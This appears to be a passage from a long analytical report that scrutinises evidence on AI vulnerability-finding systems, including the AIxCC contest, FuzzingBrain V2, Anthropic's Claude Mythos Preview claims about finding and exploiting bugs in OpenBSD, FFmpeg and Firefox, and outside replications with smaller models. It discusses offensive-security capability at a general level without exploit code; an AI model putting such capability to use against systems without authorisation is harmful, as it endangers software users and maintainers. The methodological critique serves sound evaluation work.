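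Several systems broke down. Those from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, possibly because the compiled files for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even ATLANTIS failed without warning on every project based on one Java library. A company buying a bug-finding system should count such failures against it, but they are weak evidence about whether the underlying method or model could have found the bugs.

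Systems could also make mistakes when using the shared oracle. One bug crashed the program only on the second attempt with the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some systems tried this one only once and discarded a valid proof of the bug.

Teams also chose their own models, and the number of tokens they got per dollar varied widely. Trail of Bits, which avoided the most expensive reasoning models, sent its models 12.8 billion input tokens, while Team Atlanta sent 4.1 billion and paid more. The results therefore compare whole systems under a spending limit, and cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold as a crossed design can.

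Most of the effort came before the scored round began. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025) describes two years of work on its system, Buttercup. Each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal (DARPA, 2024). Each team also received $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits for development, and could pay for more itself. Three unscored practice rounds gave the teams 47 more projects to find problems in. Team sizes also varied. Virtualization Review's *AIxCC find and fix flaws in software automatically* (2025) gives about 30 people for Team Atlanta and 8 to 10 for Trail of Bits.

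If Team Atlanta used all of its $250,000 in development credits, the credits would add about $5,800 to the cost of each of its 43 proofs, not counting salaries. A claim about the cost of producing these results from scratch should include that amount, but a claim about the cost of searching one more program should not, because someone who reuses the finished system wouldn't have to pay it again.

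The 63 planted bugs are also less varied than one might expect from their number. Five are the same mistake repeated in one function of shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. A few are artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a hacking contest. The organizers made most of the bugs in three of the C programs easy to find because they wanted to test patching there. The competition also had only one scored round, and a second could easily have changed the order of teams as close as Trail of Bits and Theori.

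### From the semifinal to the final

The systems found 37% of the planted bugs in the semifinal in August 2024 and 86% in the final. Axios presented the improvement as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing. Better models probably helped, but the teams also had another year to work on their systems, and the planted bugs were different. Trail of Bits wrote in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that the final rounds also allowed more time for each project, larger budgets and a wider choice of models.

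### FuzzingBrain V2 and its 36 of 40

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) reported that its new system had found 36 of the contest's 40 planted C bugs. It listed Team Atlanta with 29 and the system's first version, which came fourth in the final, with 14. This comparison is harder to interpret because the new system worked under very different conditions.

| Condition | Finalists in 2025 | FuzzingBrain V2 |
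|---|---|---|
| Entry point and error detector | Had to try the possible combinations | Received the correct pair for each bug |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4, o3, GPT-4.1 and others of that time | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all released after the final |
| Time limit | 6 or 12 hours per project | 2 or 4 hours per challenge |
| Spending limit | $85,000 for compute and $50,000 for models, across all projects | $150 or $400 per challenge |
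| Developers' knowledge of the bugs | None before the round | Had competed in the final and could study the results |

Giving the system the correct pair of entry point and error detector is a substantial hint. Wireshark has 47 entry points, and a planted bug in the video decoder dav1d shows up only with a particular error detector. Several finalists had included that detector, but only Trail of Bits handled the bug correctly. FuzzingBrain V2 started with the right detector and found the bug. Sheng and colleagues chose this setup to test how well the system detects bugs without the complications of running many searches in parallel. The experiment is sensible, but the finalists' scores are the wrong baseline for it.

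Zhang, Park and colleagues provide a much better baseline. After the contest, they ran a plain fuzzer that also had the right entry points, and it found 30 of the same 40 bugs, one more than Team Atlanta had found in the final. FuzzingBrain V2's lead over comparable fuzzing is therefore about six bugs, though the fuzzer had three runs and longer time limits.

Some of that lead looks like a real advance. FuzzingBrain V2 found two bugs in curl that the fuzzer and all seven finalists had missed. One of them required working out an encryption scheme from the source code and producing a correctly encrypted message. However, the developers knew about these bugs, and they do not report results on a set kept out of development. Contamination of the models is a smaller concern, because the organizers did not plan to release the challenge code until October 2025.

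Sheng and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.5, and it found 26 of the bugs. It received the same hint about entry points and detectors, plus up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. This comparison is fairer than the one with the finalists and suggests that the specialized scaffold helped. But the paper gives no total for the first version of FuzzingBrain with the new models and the same hints, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 14 to 36 came from the redesign.

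The paper's cost figures are unusually complete. Successful searches cost an average of $19.40 in one type of challenge and $35.20 in the other, but these are hindsight costs, which leave out failed searches. The search cost, which includes them, was $1,785.60, or about $50 per bug found. More than half of this, about $945, was spent looking for four bugs that the system never found. The total seems to cover only the use of models, so it is not comparable with the finalists' combined spending on models and compute.

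The paper is less clear about the real vulnerabilities that FuzzingBrain V2 found. The abstract reports 29 in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed, but the results section reports 41 in 19 projects, with 26 confirmed and 23 fixed. Each project had a budget of about $200, but the list includes only projects in which the system found something. The paper does not give the number of projects in which it found nothing, so the total cost of finding these vulnerabilities is unknown.

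## What Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a month before the FuzzingBrain V2 paper. The company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers because of the model's hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the technical evidence. It describes searches of real software, gives the cost of two of them, and compares Mythos Preview with earlier models on other tests. It does not report how an earlier model did on the searches that produced the best-known bugs.

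### How the scaffold worked

Anthropic's researchers had used the same scaffold in earlier searches with older models. Claude first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5. The scaffold then started many agents in parallel, each told to focus on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated files.

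Each agent was Mythos Preview running in Claude Code, inside a container that held the program and its source code and had no internet access. Its prompt was a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The agent could read the code, run the program, add debugging code and test its guesses. It then reported either no bug or a bug with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it. A final agent judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting, which filtered out genuine but minor problems.

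People did much less in this setup than in Heelan's experiment, because Claude chose which files to search and the prompt that Carlini and colleagues describe did not name a type of bug. Agents also had no internet access, so they could not look up answers online. People still chose the programs and concentrated on memory-safety bugs, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm those automatically.

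The scaffold could miss bugs at two points that the published results do not measure. If Claude gave a low rank to a file with a serious bug, the search might end before any agent reached it. The final agent could also dismiss a real bug before a person saw the report. Anthropic could estimate both error rates by running the scaffold on programs with known bugs, or by having experts read a random sample of the rejected reports.

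### The cost of searching OpenBSD and FFmpeg

The best-known discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD handles acknowledgments of network data. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

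If the whole search cost $20,000 and the successful run cost $50, the search cost 400 times as much as the run. Both published figures are upper limits, so the true ratio could be lower or higher.

The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost was roughly $330 to $560 per finding. This average is the more useful figure for someone who wants to fix as many OpenBSD bugs as possible. How useful it is depends on how serious the other findings were, and Carlini and colleagues say only that the 27-year-old bug was the most critical. Someone who wants a bug at least that serious should budget for something closer to the cost of the whole search.

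Mythos Preview may find the OpenBSD bug much more often than once in 1,000 runs when it starts on the right file. The agents had different files to focus on, and most of them probably had almost no chance of finding this bug. Suppose that only one agent started on the faulty file and succeeded. One success in one run is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate from 2.5% to 100%. At $50 a run, finding the bug again would then cost between $50 and $2,000 on average for someone who already knew which file to search. To learn the actual rate, Anthropic would have to run the model on that file repeatedly.

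If the ranking works, the first hundred runs find more bugs than the last hundred, and spending another $20,000 would probably find fewer new bugs than the first $20,000 did.

For FFmpeg, the video-processing program, Carlini and colleagues report several hundred runs that cost about $10,000 in total. The best-known finding was a 16-year-old bug in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. They do not think it is critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes outside the proper memory and would be hard to exploit. The search also found other bugs in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 decoders, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of these by the time of the post. Carlini and colleagues do not report the cost of the run that found the H.264 bug or the total number of confirmed bugs, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate a cost per finding.

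Anthropic reports these costs in dollars without token counts, so outsiders also cannot adjust them for later price changes. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If the search costs use those prices without discounts, an average OpenBSD run of $20 could cover at most 800,000 input tokens or 160,000 output tokens.

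### Tests that compared models

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, on three tests with a known number of runs. The table lists these tests alongside the two searches.

| Test | Task | Runs per model | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Find unknown bugs | About 1,000, under $20,000 | Several dozen findings | Not reported |
| FFmpeg | Find unknown bugs | Several hundred, about $10,000 | Several important bugs | Not reported |
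| OSS-Fuzz programs | Cause the most serious crash possible | About 7,000 | 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, 10 in the highest | About 250 to 275 in the two lowest, none in the highest |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known bug from a description | 1,507 | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit known bugs | 250 for Mythos Preview | 181 successes | 2 successes |

The OSS-Fuzz test is the best evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Claude Opus 4.6 at finding bugs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source programs from Google's fuzzing service. They graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview caused a crash in one of the two lowest tiers on 8.5% of the entry points, and Opus 4.6 did so on just under 4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller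 model, did about as well as Opus.

A difference this large over 7,000 runs is very unlikely to be luck, but it is a much smaller improvement than the one on the Firefox test. In the two lowest tiers, Mythos Preview produced a little more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. The gap was much wider for serious crashes. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while the best result for each older model was a single crash in the third tier. That task combines discovery with exploitation, so the ten successes could come from finding better bugs, exploiting similar bugs more effectively, or both.

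These numbers are also counts of crashes, and many crashes can come from one bug, as Klees and colleagues showed for fuzzers. Programs in this collection average about seven entry points, and a single defect may be reachable from several of them. Each model got the same number of runs, but Carlini and colleagues do not say whether each run had the same limit on tokens or money. If Mythos Preview used twice as many tokens per run, part of its lead would come from the extra tokens. Counting distinct bugs at several levels of spending would separate these effects.

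CyberGym tests something closer to recognition, because it uses bugs that people had already found in open-source software and gives the model a general description of each one. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead is much larger than chance would explain, but the bugs are historical, so contamination could have helped either model. Carlini and colleagues give the same reason for turning to zero-days. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux vulnerabilities, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

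### What 181 Firefox exploits means

The most quoted comparison is that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Firefox 181 times and Opus 4.6 only twice. The technical post does not give the number of attempts Mythos Preview made. According to the system card, Anthropic sorted crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five trials on each, 250 in total. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 72.4% of its trials and gained partial control in another 29 (11.6%).

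The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from a March experiment in which Anthropic made several hundred attempts for about $4,000, or about $2,000 for each of the two exploits. Anthropic later turned the experiment into the 250-trial test but has not published the cost of Mythos Preview's trials, so readers cannot convert the 90-fold increase in successes into an increase per dollar.

Every trial started with a known crash, so the test measured exploitation, not vulnerability discovery. Anthropic also removed several protections, including the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised page can do. An exploit that worked in the test would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

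Almost all of the 181 successful runs used the same two bugs, even when the model had been told to start from another category of crash. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, and not reliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better after the removal. Anthropic's researchers suspect that it had been spending its effort on two promising bugs that it could not exploit.

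This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting these particular bugs. It provides less evidence about bugs in general, because the same two flaws came up repeatedly across the 250 trials. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie describe the result as "181 usable attacks", which overstates both how varied the attacks were and how well they would work against a real browser.

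Anthropic's researchers recognized that they needed better measurements. In May, Cheng and colleagues described the zero-day searches as a qualitative evaluation and reported results from newer tests with stated limits. On ExploitGym, which has 898 known vulnerabilities and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. The shared time limit doesn't equalize spending, but it lets readers see how much time each model had. The test also supplies the bug in advance, so it doesn't show how many unknown bugs Opus 4.6 would have found in OpenBSD.

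A smaller test in the same post does include discovery. Cheng and colleagues asked models to find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money, and counted the best result from eight attempts. All the flaws became public after the models' training cutoffs. Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. Much of that gap comes from contracts that only one or two models could exploit, so a different set of 12 could have given a very different ratio between the two totals.

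Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on tests of skills such as exploit development. In September, Anthropic was still using the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests to compare newer models.

### Five million passes over a faulty line

In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The announcement does not give a source for that figure, identify the tools or define a hit. Carlini and colleagues do not repeat the figure in their account of the bug, though they write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it.

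How much testing five million hits represents depends on what counts as a hit. H.264 divides each frame of video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 1920 by 1080 frame has about 8,160 blocks. If the line ran once per block, five million hits would take only about 613 frames, or 20 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If each hit instead means a different file that reached the line, fuzzers did much more testing.

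Even five million different files might have had little chance of triggering the bug, because it appears only when a single frame contains more than 65,000 separate sections, called slices, and ordinary video uses a handful. Much as with the SQLite bug, coverage feedback gives a fuzzer little help, because once the fuzzer has reached the line, adding more slices may not take it to any new code.

The claim does show that reaching a line of code doesn't necessarily test it, and Mythos Preview seems to have identified a condition that random changes would rarely produce. Readers would need the six facts about the fuzzer listed in the discussion of Big Sleep to conclude that the model outperformed fuzzing, but Anthropic gives none of them.

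Anthropic could have afforded a dedicated comparison. At the invented price used earlier, five cents per CPU-hour, the $10,000 it spent on FFmpeg would buy 200,000 CPU-hours. A fuzzing specialist might prefer to spend part of the money on a program that generates valid video files with extreme values, such as huge numbers of slices. That fuzzer might find this bug quickly, but somebody would have to think of testing the number of slices without knowing about the bug.

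### How well the severity ratings held up

At the time of the post, Anthropic said it had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but people had checked only a small share of them. That count of thousands depends on Claude's own severity ratings. To support those ratings, Carlini and colleagues cite a review of 198 reports, in which outside experts gave the same severity as Claude 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

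The 95% confidence interval around that 89% would be about 84% to 93% if the 198 reviewed reports were a random sample, but they probably were not, because Anthropic sent its experts the bugs it considered most severe. This selection makes high agreement easier to reach. If the experts rated 85% of the bugs critical, a program that labeled every report critical would match them 85% of the time. A table of Claude's ratings against the experts' ratings would show how much better Claude did than such a program. It would also help to know whether the experts saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, since people tend to be influenced by a rating they have already seen.

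Later reviews were less favorable. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as both real and high or critical, so about 69% of the real ones kept a high or critical rating. If the 89% exact agreement in the early sample had applied evenly to all the model's ratings, one would expect this share to be at least 89%, because a bug that moved from critical to high still counts. Either the early sample was a poor guide to the rest, or the reviewers became stricter.

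Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports an even larger drop among 27 findings with CVE numbers, using figures from the security company Echo. Fourteen ended up with a different severity rating from Claude's, and Claude had rated 13 of those too high. Only one of its eight critical ratings stayed critical. In one case, the software's maintainers cut the rating from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That requirement is hard to learn from source code alone. The 27 bugs are a small and unusual group, but the pattern matches the May update, in which Claude was much better at finding real defects than at judging how dangerous they were.

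The number of false positives is uncertain for a similar reason. Carlini and colleagues write that AddressSanitizer perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinations, citing as evidence that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported. In its own account of that work, Anthropic lists 22 vulnerabilities and says that some of the reports turned out not to be relevant to security. All 112 reports may have described genuine crashes, but only about a fifth led to a recognized vulnerability. No comparable test exists for flaws that cause no memory error, such as a way to log in without a password, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot validate those findings as reliably.

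Schneier and Lie object that Anthropic showed the public a "highlight reel" and did not disclose how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. This omission matters most to someone who wants to use the model without Anthropic's filters and contractors. They cannot work out from the false-alarm rate among reports that reached human reviewers how many bad or good reports the final agent had already removed.

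### What Anthropic could have disclosed

Carlini and colleagues had good reason to withhold the details of most bugs, since more than 99% were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They also checked reports before sending them out to avoid overwhelming maintainers, which slowed patching further. They acknowledge that withholding details makes some of their claims difficult to verify.

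But Anthropic could have published much of the missing information without revealing any bugs. The most useful addition would be Opus 4.6's results on OpenBSD and FFmpeg at the same budget. The scaffold already existed and had worked with older models, so this would have required little more than changing the model and spending up to another $30,000. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 had found high- and critical-severity bugs "almost everywhere we looked", including in the Linux kernel, so it might have found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. As with AFL and Big Sleep, a fair comparison would count every bug that each model found, not only the famous ones.

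Anthropic also does not report how many hours people spent on triage. Outside reviewers reproduced each bug, reassessed its severity, checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers. If this took four hours per finding at $150 an hour, checking forty findings from OpenBSD would cost $24,000, more than the company spent on the search. The real cost could be much lower for simple crashes or much higher for subtle bugs, and a software maintainer would need to know it when deciding whether to use such a system.

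The post includes a few failures to exploit bugs. Mythos Preview could not write a working exploit for a bug it had found in virtual machine software. It also failed to exploit the Linux kernel remotely, even after several thousand scans. But Carlini and colleagues do not list the programs they searched, so readers cannot tell how many searches found little or nothing. If they searched ten programs at $20,000 each and two produced serious bugs, the cost per successful program would be $100,000. If all ten did, it would be $20,000. Anthropic could have published the number of programs, the spending on each and the number of confirmed bugs without naming the programs.

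Schneier and Lie suspect that the model does worse on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial control systems. This is plausible, but they do not test it, and Anthropic's selected examples cannot show whether it is true.

### Cryptographic commitments to undisclosed bugs

Anthropic published cryptographic commitments so that outsiders could check some of its claims later. These use a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to construct two documents with the same hash. Anthropic can therefore publish the hash of a bug report while keeping the report secret. When it releases the report, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash.

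Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes for reports and exploits involving browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and other software. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the people responsible for the software. The 135 days are counted separately for each bug, so the April post does not set a single deadline for publishing all the documents.

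A matching hash proves that Anthropic had that document when it published the hash, which would help settle a dispute over whether the company found a bug before somebody else announced it. It cannot show that the report is correct, that the bug is serious or that the model found it without help. Carlini and colleagues point out that the committed files could even be empty. Even if all 15 documents are excellent, they are weak evidence about the quality of thousands.

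Anthropic has since built a much larger ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on November 2, 2026, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers the bug's location, the steps to reproduce it, and any severity ratings from Claude and the outside reviewers at the time. Once Anthropic releases a document, readers can see whether it has changed those ratings. Hashes stay in the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws a finding, so it cannot quietly remove mistakes.

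The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so bad reports that reviewers reject beforehand may never appear. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in public. VulnCheck, a security company, criticized the ledger for not linking entries to CVE numbers or giving the details behind severity scores. It also found the disclosure deadlines hard to follow because of extensions and exceptions. The dashboard now lists CVE numbers for findings whose details are public.

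The documents behind the hashes do not include the number of runs or their cost. Anthropic could record these the same way, by publishing a hash of the complete log at the end of each search. The log would list the program searched, the model, and every run with its cost and result. Anthropic would keep the log secret until the maintainers had fixed the bugs, then release it so that readers could count the failures as well as the successes.

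## How outsiders tested the Mythos Preview claims

Most outsiders could not use Mythos Preview, so they could not repeat Anthropic's searches. Within weeks, several instead tried other models on the bugs that Anthropic had made public. The lead developer of curl received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of his code, and Epoch AI looked for the model's effect in public vulnerability records.

### Small models on isolated functions

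AISLE sells a competing AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial reason to play down Anthropic's model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, responded within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how small, cheap models did on two of the best-known bugs.

One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. FreeBSD's network file server copied data from an incoming message into a fixed 128-byte space without checking that the data would fit. Fort gave eight models the function containing the flaw and asked them, in a single call with no tools, to assess its security. All eight identified the bug. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

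Fort had also told the models that the function handled network data and that the length of the data came from the incoming message. That is a large part of the answer, since the bug is a failure to check that length.

The other bug was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which depends on an overflow when the code compares numbers that are too far apart. Results varied widely. GPT-OSS-120b gave a full account and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted, and Kimi K2 gave a partial account. Fort graded the other six models from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had analyzed the FreeBSD bug well but called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider this kind of overflow.

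Fort concludes that ability in security work is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. He also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is safe. Several small models got it right while many larger ones did not, and GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on the OpenBSD test, got it wrong. But rankings based on one question also depend partly on chance. OpenAI's o4-mini answered the Java question correctly in one run out of three. The OpenBSD grades come from one call per model, so some of the jaggedness might disappear if he repeated the test on more bugs.

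### The same function after the fix

A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran each version through the models three times. These are the results for the six models with a full set of runs.

| Model | Correct on the vulnerable function | Correct on the patched function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
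| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

This control makes the original eight out of eight weaker evidence that the models can detect the bug, because a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored the same. Three of the models did answer "vulnerable" on the patched function. They usually argued that a negative length could get past the new check, but the code stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

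Together, the six models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the vulnerable function and in 12 of 18 on the patched one. A report was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the bug was there as when it wasn't. If one function in 1,000 had such a bug and the models raised false alarms at the same rate on all the others, they would flag about 666 harmless functions along with the real bug. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because a freshly patched function looks more like a vulnerable one than most code does.

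Even GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score is weak evidence that it can recognize safe code. It gave only three answers, all about one function, and three correct answers are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 71% at the 95% confidence level.

In a much larger test, *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) also found that models good at one of these skills were not always good at the other. It tested 27 models on finding the vulnerable files in a program and on not reporting vulnerabilities in patched programs. GPT-5.5 was the best at finding the files but relatively prone to false alarms on patched code, while GPT-5 Nano was weak at finding the files but good at avoiding false alarms. Some models scored well on patched code only because they barely attempted the task. A patched-code control is therefore useful only alongside a test on vulnerable code.

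### AISLE's case for the system

Fort argues that the advantage in this field comes from the system rather than the model. He describes finding vulnerabilities as a series of different jobs (choosing code to examine, spotting the flaw, checking the report and writing a fix), not all of which need the best available model. He points out that Anthropic's scaffold closely resembles those that AISLE and others had already built. AISLE had used its own to find more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, and says that Anthropic's models did not consistently outperform others in it. If a cheap model can spot a flaw when it sees the right code, a defender could run it on all the code, and the wider coverage could make up for its lower skill.

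Fort gave the models the function that contained the bug, so they did not have to search for it. Finding that function is much of the work, and Fort concedes that his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He responds that a good scaffold cuts the code into similar pieces anyway. That is true, but the scaffold also gives the model every harmless piece, and most of the small models could not tell the harmless version of this function from the dangerous one. His argument therefore depends on having a filter that removes the false alarms.

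Fort accepts this and treats the patched-code results as more evidence that the system matters. Those results show that a weak model needs a good filter, but not how much a stronger model would add to the same system.

### Scanning whole kernels with nano-analyzer

To answer the objection, Fort built nano-analyzer, a scanner that gets no help in choosing where to look. *System Over Model* describes it as a single Python program that sends every source file through three stages. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, uses it to look for bugs, and then rechecks each finding over several rounds. The model can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it can't run anything.

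He first tried it on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD bug. Six models found the bug in 13 of 18 runs, and after the fix they correctly reported nothing about it in 17 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-20b raised no false alarms here, though it had raised one on the patched function every time when used alone. The extra checking seems to have helped a great deal, but the score counts only false reports about this one bug, so a run that reported other, nonexistent flaws in the file would still have passed.

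The choice of test bugs also favored the scanner. Fort included one of the OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's main system had discovered, choosing the one that nano-analyzer found most reliably. He writes that the scanner would probably miss many of the others. A later AISLE benchmark, *HoF-Bench*, gives a better idea of recall. A similarly minimal scanner using only small models rediscovered up to 65 of the benchmark's 95 vulnerabilities (68%) when given the right files. AISLE's AI system had already found all 95, so the benchmark leaves out any bugs that were too hard for that system.

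Fort then used nano-analyzer with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model, to scan the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own checks. AISLE sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, with help from coding assistants. Some were real, including one bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. FreeBSD's security team was investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old.

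This is much better evidence for AISLE's position than the isolated functions, because nobody had told the scanner where these bugs were. But Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were false, and nobody seems to have checked a sample of the hundreds below them, so the false-positive rate of the full scan is unknown.

Model calls cost less than $100 in total for the FreeBSD scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the benchmark tests. Like Anthropic's search costs, that figure leaves out the time people spent on review. At $150 an hour, spending one hour on each of 40 findings would cost $6,000, more than 60 times as much as the model calls.

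Fort puts his costs at less than a hundredth of the tens of thousands of dollars that Anthropic quoted for its searches. This compares the cost of rechecking a file known to contain a bug with the cost of searching a whole system for unknown bugs. Comparing the two OpenBSD searches would be fairer. Anthropic's search cost up to 200 times as much, but it produced several dozen findings, including the 27-year-old bug. Fort reports only that AISLE sent the OpenBSD developers several candidates. He does not report testing nano-analyzer on the 27-year-old bug.

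### An independent run of nano-analyzer

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar measured some of what Fort left out. The researcher describes running the published scanner on about 50 files of FreeBSD's networking code from before the fix, using two models that work on a home computer. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 30 findings. clearbluejar checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which was not the famous bug. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner produced 21 findings and again missed the famous bug.

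The misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the bug in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed 11 of 14 repeats of the checking stage. Anyone who stopped after the first run of each would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

The false positives were a more lasting problem. Thirty findings from 50 files is 0.6 per file, while "hundreds" from Fort's 35,000 files is less than 0.03. The difference could come from the models, the settings or the code, since networking code handles a lot of outside data and gives a scanner more to flag. A user therefore cannot assume that using another model or scanning another program will produce a shortlist as manageable as Fort's.

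clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to 4. In a separate check, the new stage kept a correct report of the famous bug five times out of five. All of the work cost about $12. It supports Fort's claim that a better system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, though clearbluejar designed the stage after reading the false positives it was meant to remove, and it may do less well on new code.

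AISLE has also found new FreeBSD bugs with its main system. It says that it and Anthropic each received credit for three security advisories in the same release cycle. Those are small numbers, and neither company's spending on the discoveries is public. To compare how much the model and the system each contribute, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and a small model in both companies' scaffolds at equal cost.

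### Older models with the right file

One gap in Anthropic's evidence was the lack of results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same targets. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* partly fills it. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, published the test a week after the announcement. It ran Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source scaffold, and gave them the file containing each bug. The model divided each file into chunks (42 for the FreeBSD file), and a separate agent examined each chunk.

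Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found the FreeBSD bug and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three runs. Neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg bug or one in wolfSSL, but Vidoc called both models' results on these partial. In the best wolfSSL run, the model found the right place in the code and noticed that a check was missing, but was wrong about which check and why it mattered.

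The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on OpenBSD is less certain than it looks. If the two models were equally good and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model 10% of the time. It matters more that Opus 4.6 found the bug at all. A scan cost less than $30 per file, so scanning 1,000 files would cost up to $30,000, not far from the $20,000 upper limit Anthropic gives for its 1,000 runs on OpenBSD. Opus 4.6, an older model, might well have found Anthropic's most famous bug on a similar budget.

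Vidoc does not say how many other reports the agents produced, so the correct one may have been hard to pick out in a real search. It also does not say whether the agents could use the internet, where descriptions of the bugs were already available.

A more controlled test gave worse results. For *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) chose six bugs linked to Mythos Preview. They gave three models the right files, no internet access, and the same limits on steps, tokens and time. Each model had three attempts at each bug. GPT-5.5 found the assigned bug in 5 of 18 attempts, the Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the Claude result may come from a much older model.

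| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD bug | OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single calls | The function, with some context | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full, 1 in part |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | The file | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |
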